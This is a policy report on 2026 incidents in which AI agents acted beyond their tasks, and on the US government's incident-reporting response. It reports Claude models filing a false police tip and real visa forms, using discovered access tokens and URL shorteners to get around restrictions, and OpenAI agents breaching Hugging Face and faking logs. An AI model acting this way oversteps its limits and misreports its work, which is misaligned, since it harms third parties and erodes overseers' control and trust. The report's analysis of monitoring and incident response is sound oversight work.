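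Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found no other cases as serious as the four breaches. But Anthropic's records do not cover everything its models do. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, so a government that tests models may learn of an incident before the developer does.

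The visa applications and the police tip came to light when Anthropic began looking for less serious cases. It described these on October 9 in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four categories:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction on data that required an access token or a fee;
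- using URL-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In one test, Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken. It could not click through a local government's property map, so it found access tokens in the site's settings file and used them to get the data directly from the server. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public knows more about the tip and the visa applications because the police and the State Department gave their own accounts.

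### The false tip and the visa applications

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, had a tip form. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", then submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

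A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have "only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible because a false tip would not have helped the model. According to Mint, Claude's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not mention forms. But a detective reading the tip could not have known that it was example content, and a version with a name and phone number might have got past the filter.

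A State Department official said the visa case involved 19 applications for nonimmigrant visas in one month and one in another. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), a piece on an opinion site, dates the 19 to August 2025 and the single application to May 2026, but Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, puts both months in 2026.

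In a test described in Anthropic's report, an unreleased research model could not use a practice form and submitted the real one instead. It did this several times, which would explain the 19 visa applications in a single month. But as PJ Media points out, Anthropic does not name the agency that received the forms, so the link to the visa applications is an inference, though a strong one.

Anthropic calls most of the behavior in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task. The practice form is a good example, but the police tip isn't, because nothing had blocked the model. Training a model to give up when it is blocked might have prevented the visa applications, but probably not the tip. To prevent the tip, Anthropic needed clearer instructions or a technical block on submitting forms.

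### How long each step took

The Philadelphia dates come from the police statement reported in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The White House said only that Anthropic had discovered the visa incidents in "late September", which the table lists as September 21 to 30.

| Interval | Police tip | Visa application of May 2026 | 19 visa applications of August |
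|---|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 72 days | About 4 to 5 months | About 3 to 9 weeks if in 2026; about 13 to 14 months if in 2025 |
| Detection to notice to the affected body | 9 days | 8 to 17 days | 8 to 17 days |
| Notice to publication | 2 days | 1 day | 1 day |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They said Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards so that its tests do not affect city systems without the city's knowledge. The delay was 81 days, closer to three months. Most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip, as with OpenAI and the Medicare portal, so notifying the police faster would have shortened the delay by nine days at most.

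Those nine days are still hard to justify. Anthropic had the text of the tip, the date and the name of the website, and it could have told the police in one email. It told them on October 7, the State Department on October 8 and the White House on October 9, the day it published its report. The dates suggest that Anthropic timed its notices to the publication, perhaps so that it could check all the cases first. The wait did no harm in Philadelphia because the tip was already in a spam folder, but Anthropic could not be sure of that until the police looked.

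Anthropic acted before it told anyone. The police say the company ended the testing process behind the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It has also stopped some public evaluations and moved others offline or rebuilt them so that they do not touch live websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Anthropic says it has put tighter limits on its web-fetching tool and built software that detects and blocks such behavior. These changes should reduce the number of incidents, but they will also make the tests less realistic, and Anthropic was using live websites to find out how its models handle real tasks.

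### "Not optional"

The White House responded the same day with a statement from the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had created five days earlier. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the statement. The force said that "this notification and remediation process is not optional" and that companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat.

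OpenAI had confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, so Anthropic's was the second disclosure about federal systems within weeks. Anthropic wrote of "minimal real-world impact", while the force referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud normally involves an intent to deceive, which Anthropic effectively denied in its explanation of the police tip.

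According to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, the force also demanded full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, and its chair, Jay Clayton, wanted Anthropic to be fully open with everyone affected and the public.

The press statement named no penalty and probably created no new legal duty, because a federal body normally needs authority from Congress to bind companies and usually has to propose a rule and take public comments first. A company that kept quiet about an incident could still face legal trouble under laws that existed on October 8. Some of the force's members, including a consumer protection official, have powers of their own that they could use. Companies can infer from the statement how such officials are likely to view a concealed incident, and their lawyers would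 take that seriously.

The statement is much less useful as an instruction. A duty to report needs to define an incident, name a recipient and specify when the deadline starts to run. The word "immediately" does not settle whether nine days is too long, or whether a company must report an event before it has confirmed what happened. Anthropic had already told the force about its incidents when the force issued the statement, so the statement did not test whether companies would comply.

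A week later, three federal agencies supplied a definition and a set of channels. They made all of it voluntary.

### The federal key practices

The three agencies were NIST, the NSA and CISA. Their guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, came out on October 16, 2026. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. CAISI, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, wrote NIST's part. The ten practices follow the course of an incident.

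| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organization and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analyzing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

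**What counts as an incident.** The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. These can be implicit, so breaking an unwritten rule can count. The incident does not have to cause harm or affect anyone outside the company. This definition is far broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident. It would cover both the takeover of an internal server by OpenAI's agents in early July and the attack on Hugging Face that followed.

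The guidance also covers near-misses, which the agencies define much as the Frontier Model Forum does. If an agent tried to submit a live government form and a network filter stopped it, that would probably count as a near-miss. Near-misses are useful to investigators because they can reveal a weak control before the weakness causes damage.

The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. The same event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's network. But an AI system can also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making an unauthorized payment, messaging an outsider or moving a machine.

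"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If an agent follows hidden instructions on a web page, or if someone has built a backdoor into the model, the agencies treat the action as instructed. The hidden text alone would therefore not make the invented water-utility case a control incident, even though the developer lost control of its agent.

The exclusion separates cases where an agent obeyed an attacker from cases where it broke the rules unprompted. Engineers need to block the attacker in the first case and examine the model and its training in the second. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

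The developer may not know on the first day whether anyone planted an instruction, and it has to find out before it can classify the event. Arnold and Llerena found the same difficulty with deception in the California law. The distinction also makes no difference to the victim. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, calls it a blind spot. A developer could avoid the problem by sending a first notice for either kind of event and classifying it later.

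**Preparation and monitoring.** The agencies recommend giving an agent access only to what its task requires and limiting its network connections, if possible to a list of approved addresses. They also say operators should state the scope of each task clearly, build a way to stop the agent quickly, and expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An approved list that omitted the State Department's website would have blocked the visa applications. Such a list would have been less practical in the Philadelphia test, which used random web pages, but a monitored gateway could have let the model read pages but not submit forms.

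Developers should decide in advance how to recognize and score incidents, hold drills, and open a channel through which outsiders can report problems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that developers can catch an agent that has strayed by planting canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when touched. They should also attack their own monitors to see whether these can be fooled.

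After an incident, developers should preserve the model's weights and its training, testing and deployment environments, as far as an investigation requires. Logs record which commands an agent ran, but investigators may also have to run the same model in the same setting to see whether it repeats the behavior. They cannot do this if the company has changed the model or deleted the test.

Logs can also be unreliable, as METR found when OpenAI's agents faked parts of theirs. The Mitiga executive therefore recommends keeping records where the agent can't access them and treating the agent's own account as a claim to be checked. He notes that the federal monitoring practice lists the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in finding gaps,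 but this one is relevant to Anthropic's cases, where Mythos 5 used tokens it had found to get its map data.

Developers should restore the affected systems, determine the extent of the damage and find the root cause, not just fix the flaw that the agent used. They should also record their decisions, including the remaining risks, according to a Russian trade-press summary, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). Together, these findings and records would make up most of an after-action report, which explains what happened, why, and what responders changed.

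Before restarting agents, the developer should check that monitors, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. Senior leaders should approve the restart only if they find the risk acceptable. A search for the root cause might have delayed OpenAI's restart of its hacking evaluations in July, although leaders who misunderstood the earlier warnings could still have approved it.

Developers should report to CISA whatever the law on cybersecurity incidents requires, and they can voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The Vanguard USA lists no role for the Super Intelligence Force. A company could therefore follow the guidance closely, report to all three agencies, and still fail to notify the Force, which had called notification compulsory.

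Because the guidance is voluntary, a company risks little by staying silent and has little reason to argue that an event was not "significant" enough to report. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each developer can set its own scale.

NIST is already planning a broader revision. On November 2 it published the results of its May workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to update its general guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Anthropic's October cases would mostly belong in the second part, which NIST has not yet committed to producing.

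### The visa applications as an incident report

The table below applies the guidance to the visa case. It assumes that Anthropic's practice-form test and the State Department's 20 applications are the same case. Anthropic may have written its own, fuller report.

| Item | What a report could record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An unreleased model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the live website | The year of the 19 August applications |
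| Classification | Control incident: no known attacker, and the real form lay outside the task | Whether the actions were "significant" |
| Evidence | Test transcripts, the model's weights, the practice form, the department's record of each submission | How much of the test setup Anthropic preserved |
| Immediate cause | The practice form failed to open or closed, and the model had access to the live site | Why the practice form failed, and why nothing stopped the model from submitting the real one |
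| Root cause | A tendency to work around obstacles, which Anthropic is trying to reduce through training | How training produced this tendency, and whether the changes work |
| Effect | The department processed no applications and found no compromise of its systems | How much staff time the applications cost |
| Affected party | State Department, told on October 8 | Whether an earlier notice would have changed anything |
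| Other government recipients | Super Intelligence Force, told on October 9; CAISI and the NSA, voluntarily; CISA, if a legal duty applies | Whether Anthropic also told these three agencies |
| Resumption | Some tests ended, others moved offline or rebuilt; new blocks on web tools | Who approved the restart, and how they tested the blocks |
| Publication | Anthropic's report of October 9, without the department's name | Which other agencies' websites the models misused |

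The classification depends on what counts as "significant". Twenty incomplete forms that nobody processed are a small matter for a department that handles visa applications in bulk, but the model repeatedly made false submissions to a national government. If the agencies considered this too minor to be a control incident, it would still make sense to report it as a near-miss, because a model that submits an incomplete form to a live government site could foreseeably submit a complete one.

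The State Department falls under two rows of the guidance, as an affected party and as part of the government. Telling the department about the applications does not ensure that CAISI or the NSA hears about them. The visa office can delete the forms, but it would not be the office to notice if a second developer's agents had started doing the same thing.

The uncertain year matters because it determines how much an early report could have prevented. If the single application came first, in May 2026, a developer that investigated it promptly might have stopped the 19 that followed in August. If the 19 came first, in August 2025, the fault lasted about nine months, and a prompt report would have prevented only one more application.

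## The Super Intelligence Force and earlier federal committees

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 in a post on Truth Social, his social network. He chose four serving officials to lead it, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The force had no charter when it told developers on October 9 that reporting incidents was "not optional".

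| Leader | Other job | What that job covers |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence on foreign AI, among much else |
| Emil Michael, a vice chair | Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering | Military technology |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumer protection and competition cases against companies |
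| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | The federal workforce |

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the force, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

The force has no budget and no authority from Congress. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its leaders can use only the powers of their own offices. Ferguson has considerable powers as head of the FTC. By the time Trump named him, he had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments. A developer that reports an escaped agent to the force is therefore reporting it to the head of an agency that is investigating such escapes. Investigating METR could also make other outside reviewers cautious.

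### The first meeting and the 120 days

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took charge of a working group on the White House Accord, a set of promises AI companies made in September. Michael is to design a system for incident reports. The president's science advisers are to write a report on AI risk that covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan.

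The force has 120 days to produce its recommendations, but news outlets disagree about when the period began. MeriTalk (2026) links it to the force's creation on October 4, which would put the deadline at February 1, 2027. Stan counts from the adoption of the charter, which would put it at February 12. Either way, the force must finish within two weeks after January 31, the last of the Accord's deadlines, so it will have little evidence of whether developers keep their promises when it recommends how to oversee them.

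### Michael's reporting system

Michael's system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Users attempt jailbreaks all the time, so a system that collected every attempt would make the serious cases hard to find. The list also combines things people do to models with things models do unprompted. NIST, NSA and CISA treated the two separately in the guidance on control incidents they published the day after the meeting.

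That guidance already gives developers three agencies to report to. It is unclear whether Michael's system will replace those channels, collect reports from them, or become a fourth recipient of the same notice. Choosing one recipient would probably help developers more than any other part of his design, since a company dealing with a runaway agent shouldn't have to spend time comparing agencies' mandates.

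The government also has not decided whether reporting will be mandatory. On October 17 Clayton said in a television interview that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat". He cited the visa applications to explain why the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. He said of developers whose AI products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." In November Michael described progress on "national standards" for reporting safety incidents, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. Such standards can be binding or voluntary, but the force cannot make them binding by itself.

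Michael does not seem eager to involve Congress. At a conference on November 4, he warned of "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry". He said the force would publish a list of the laws and regulations that already apply to AI developers "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. The list would at least show developers which existing laws could support the demands of October 9.

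### The White House Accord

The Accord dates from a late-September White House meeting between Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and AI executives. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI business the White House called SpaceX in later statements. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to Stan. Both run large cloud services that other developers use, so the Accord leaves out two companies that may well hold evidence when an agent misbehaves.

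The one-page document contains no penalties and had no timeline when the companies signed it. Trump calls it "morally binding". The signatories promised internal controls to track what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, cooperation with independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026).

On December 3, members of the force met with the six signatories and set dates. The table is based on the White House statement, as Reuters reported it in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

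| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways" |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

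The December deadlines only require the companies to hire people and announce a process, so the companies can meet them without improving their controls. The January standards are a firmer commitment, though each company could write lenient ones unless Clayton persuades them to agree on a common set. He said in November that he was working on this with the signatories.

An auditor working under the Accord could report honestly on what it saw and still miss the early warnings if its terms were as narrow as those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research. The Accord would be more useful if the auditor could choose which records to examine and report serious findings to someone other than the client.

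None of the four milestones requires a company to report an incident to the government. An internal team might find a runaway agent sooner, but what the company does next depends on Michael's system or its own judgment.

At the December meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This was a more ordinary exchange, in which the companies had found something that might have alarmed the public and the government could say how serious it was.

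### Relief from liability

At its November 12 meeting, the force turned from demands to incentives. It wanted federal agencies to treat companies more leniently after certain cyber incidents, but news accounts differ on which companies.

According to Reuters, the members discussed ways for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes a recommendation that regulators not take enforcement action against companies whose defenses were overwhelmed by AI. Bloomberg's account, as relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, focuses on AI companies. In it, an unnamed official said the force had urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage these companies to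 report serious security incidents. The official said that agencies' standards for deciding when to act may be out of date and may discourage companies from sharing important information.

Geller's version is probably closest to the text, because he quotes it. The force refers to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That fits the Reuters account and describes companies that were attacked, not a developer whose own agent attacked someone else. On this reading, Hugging Face could have expected leniency after the July breach, but OpenAI could not. A developer would qualify if it were the victim, such as when an attacker used AI to steal its model weights.

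| Possible legal action after an incident | Does the recommendation cover it? |
|---|---|
| A federal regulator acts against a company that AI-driven attackers broke into | Yes, if the regulator follows the recommendation |
| A federal regulator acts against a developer whose agent broke into another company | Possibly on Bloomberg's account, probably not on Geller's |
| A state attorney general sues, as California's did | No |
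| A customer or another victim sues | No |
| Federal prosecutors bring criminal charges | Not on any of these accounts |

The force can only make recommendations to federal agencies, and an agency's decision to hold back does not bind states, courts or private plaintiffs. An agency that held back for 12 months could also still bring the case afterwards, because federal agencies generally have five years to seek civil penalties. A careful lawyer would want firmer protection before advising a client to volunteer information.

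Congress has given companies firmer protection than the force's temporary favor, but for a different activity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their networks for threats and share what they find, though it does not excuse them for a breach. Without the Act, "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds", as Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. A stopgap keeps the Act's protection in force only until December 11, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

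### Export controls and prosecutors

Michael also vowed in an interview to use executive tools, including export controls, if AI companies do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls let the government require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. If officials applied them to a frontier model, its developer could lose foreign customers while it waited for a license, which would hurt it far more than a fine under California's reporting law.

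Threats and relief can work together if companies know what earns each. A regulator might promise leniency to a company that reports an incident within three days and penalties to one that hides it. The force has published no such rule. "Cooperation" could mean reporting a breach, accepting a military contract or delaying a product. Export controls are also a clumsy punishment for a late notice. A company that fears these controls may tell the government what it thinks Michael wants to hear about rather than everything that matters.

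The Justice Department's task force, which the department announced on November 5, adds another risk for developers. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it. It targets foreign states and the groups they sponsor, international crime organizations, and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Attorney General Blanche said the task force would support the department's partnership with Clayton.

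Developers should welcome most of this, since foreign spies and criminals often target them and they have no law enforcement powers. The reference to corporate fraud is more worrying for them, because the Super Intelligence Force had already used the word "fraudulent" about Anthropic's incidents. A company's lawyer would want to know whether a report to Clayton's group could reach Woodward.

### Two boards that ended in January 2025

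The Biden administration had created two bodies that did parts of this work. Both belonged to the Department of Homeland Security.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for an **AI Safety and Security Board** to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, including incident response. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members in April 2024. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were not members.

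The board's main product was a framework that the department published in November 2024. It divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Developers were to test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure. Cloud providers were to set up clear ways to report suspicious activity. The framework was voluntary, and the board did not create a channel for the reports. The board gave officials access to the relevant chief executives, but chief executives rarely know exactly what an agent did in an incident that has just happened.

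The **Cyber Safety Review Board** investigated incidents. Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and it began work in February 2022 with a mix of federal officials and private security experts. A Homeland Security official chaired it, and a Google security executive was deputy chair. It published three reviews:

- In 2022 it examined Log4j, a flaw in a free piece of software that countless other programs used.
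- In 2023 it examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large companies with fairly simple methods.
- In 2024 it examined how hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service.

The Microsoft review is the most useful precedent for AI incidents. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion in June 2023 before Microsoft did and alerted the company. The hackers had forged access with a Microsoft signing key, and in September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how they got it. The board found that Microsoft did not know how they got the key and had left its inaccurate account uncorrected for months. It called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

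An outside body had checked a powerful company's account of its own failure and publicly identified the part that was wrong. Nobody has done this for all of OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure independent investigations of such incidents. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the breach, but that European rules do not require an independent external investigation.

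The review board had serious weaknesses. It could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to cooperate. Its private-sector members worked for competitors, suppliers or customers of the companies under review, and some had to step aside. Biden had ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds espionage campaign, in which Russian hackers got into federal agencies through a software update, but it reviewed the Log4j software vulnerability instead and never published a SolarWinds review.

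Both boards lost their members within a day of Trump's return to office. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and the acting Homeland Security secretary ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. The department said it wanted to eliminate the misuse of resources. The review board's ongoing investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, ended without a report.

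| | AI Safety and Security Board | Cyber Safety Review Board | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Chief executives, officials, academics, civil society | Officials and private security experts | Senior officials |
| Main work | Advice on AI in critical infrastructure | Investigating major cyber incidents | Coordinating agencies and companies; designing incident reporting |
| Power over companies | None | None | None of its own, but its members' agencies have some |
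| Published results | One voluntary framework | Three reviews | Demands for reporting; dates for the Accord |
| Lifetime | Under 9 months | About 3 years | Recommendations due in February 2027 |

### The case for and against a committee close to the president

The force is much faster than either board was. It responded to Anthropic's disclosures on the day of publication, and the signatories agreed to dates for the Accord within two months of the force's first meeting. The review board took about eight months to complete its Microsoft investigation, which is acceptable for finding causes but far too slow for warning victims.

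The force also brings together agencies that would otherwise see only their own part of a problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, attended the November meeting, where they also discussed voluntary testing of models before release. Those attending could compare incidents at different departments and order their staff to look for more.

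But someone has to read the reports first, and the force has no money to hire staff. CISA has long run a round-the-clock operations center, but it is not one of the four leaders' agencies. Unless Michael connects his system to a center like CISA's, the president's closest advisers could learn of an incident quickly and still respond slowly.

The force's lack of independence is harder to fix. Its leaders want developers to keep building, sign the Accord and work with the military, while one of those leaders is investigating the same companies. Each aim is defensible, but a group pursuing all of them will find it awkward to publish a report saying that a signatory misled the public. The risk report may not be independent either, because it presumably falls to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members have included people with a financial stake in AI.

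Developers also have to guess how the force will treat them. In October it warned them of unspecified consequences, and five weeks later it asked agencies for leniency. Changing approach can be sensible, and leniency may well produce more reports. But without a published procedure, a developer cannot know who will see its notice, whether the FTC can use it, or whether the policy will be the same next month.

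All of the force's arrangements could disappear as quickly as the two boards did. Trump created the force without Congress, and he or his successor can end it the same way. The Cyber Safety Review Board was more independent in its findings but no more secure, which suggests that an investigator of AI incidents would need to be established by statute to survive a change of president.

A temporary review board would not require a new law. When the Trump administration dismissed the previous board's members, it left Biden's 2021 order in place, so a Homeland Security secretary could in principle have appointed new members and asked them to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Congress would have to give the board subpoena power before it could demand OpenAI's records.

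## Industry sharing bodies and the proposed AI sharing center

Developers can warn one another without a subpoena or a new law. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to exchange safety information since March 2025. The federal government announced plans for its own sharing center in July 2025, but as of February 2026 the center had no opening date.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

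The agreement is voluntary and deliberately narrow. Members share information in three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum described in its May 2026 paper.

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
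| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, model autonomy |

Most of this list concerns attackers and what they might get from a model, so it covers the runaway agents of 2026 less clearly. Because the list includes model autonomy, OpenAI could have told the other members in June that its agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. But an engineer who saw this as a fault in one company's test setup would have had no obvious reason to share it.

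Recipients may use the information for nine safety and security purposes, including detecting threats, testing models, planning for incidents and developing models safely. Safe development can include generating training data to close a known safety gap. If Anthropic described a jailbreak, Google DeepMind could train its own model to resist it, but could not use the description to build a more popular chatbot. In practice, safety and commercial uses overlap, since customers also prefer a model that is hard to trick. The Forum's paper describes no way to check that members respect the limits.

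The Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, though the paper does not describe them. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Companies that warn each other about a dangerous ability could easily start discussing when to release the models that have it, and a joint decision to delay a product might look like collusion. Limiting the topics and uses of shared information helps keep members away from such discussions.

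The Forum says shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" in the first year, but the paper gives no example of an improvement and no count of the items shared. From this, outsiders can tell who takes part and what the rules allow, but not whether anyone shares much. Without revealing secrets, the Forum could publish yearly counts of the items shared in each category and of the items that led a recipient to change something.

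The events of summer 2026 provide some indirect evidence. OpenAI noticed its agents breaking rules in late May, but Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public statement in July. Either no warning went through the Forum, or one did and Anthropic did not search in response. OpenAI could not have warned anyone about the Hugging Face breach before it understood what had happened, but a short note in June about agents finding ways onto the internet would have helped any company running similar tests.

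The published description of the agreement includes no provision for sharing information with government. The Forum says it is working to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". Until such sharing is in place, an agency will learn what the members have exchanged only if one of them decides to tell it. The Forum says it is also working to bring in more developers. Two signatories of the White House Accord, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, are not members.

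### The federal plan for an AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director were to establish it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a single sector. Developers could use it to warn each other and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses to threats such as autonomous malware or a weakness in a widely used model.

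Six months later, the plan had produced only a draft memo. On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said the memo was moving between agencies and contained "a couple of different options". He said he knew of no timeline.

Andersen explained the slow pace by saying that the government did not want to duplicate what companies already had and was looking for "the right balance in the approach between government and industry leadership", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He also worried that companies would set up a parallel group if the government got the center wrong.

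It is hard to balance government and company control of a center. If officials ran it, they could give it intelligence, but companies would be more careful about what they shared. If companies ran it, they would probably speak more freely, but the center would closely resemble the Forum.

CISA was also in a weak position to push the plan through. In February it was trying to replace staff it had lost, and the White House later left it out of the Super Intelligence Force. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

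Private groups have set up sharing centers without waiting for the government. Eight large communications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, founded one in May 2026 (McCann, *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative*, 2026). A private body at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida has taken the name AI-ISAC (EIN Presswire, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025), but it is not the center that the Action Plan called for.

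The information technology sector's center, the IT-ISAC, thinks the government should drop the proposed AI sharing center. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing has no separate ISAC. It says analysts need to see all the threats to a sector together to tell members which matter most. It also says the government can already share any intelligence it has about attacks that use AI with existing centers, through the channels they use for sensitive material. According to the IT-ISAC, its members regularly discuss AI threats in dedicated groups, and other sectors' centers monitor them too.

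The IT-ISAC has an interest in this argument, since a new center could compete with it for members and the government's attention. But the argument is probably right for attacks on ordinary companies. A water utility has to block a malicious address whether a person or an AI model chose it, and WaterISAC already knows which utilities to call.

The argument is weaker when the model itself is the problem. In the visa case there was no attacker to track. Other developers needed to know how a blocked model had reached the real form, and which changes to its training or tools might prevent a repeat. An analyst who specializes in criminal hackers would have little to add there, or in a case where a model turns out to be good at designing pathogens. An AI-ISAC would need to cover model behavior and dangerous abilities as well as cyber threats to avoid duplicating much of what existing sharing bodies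 do.

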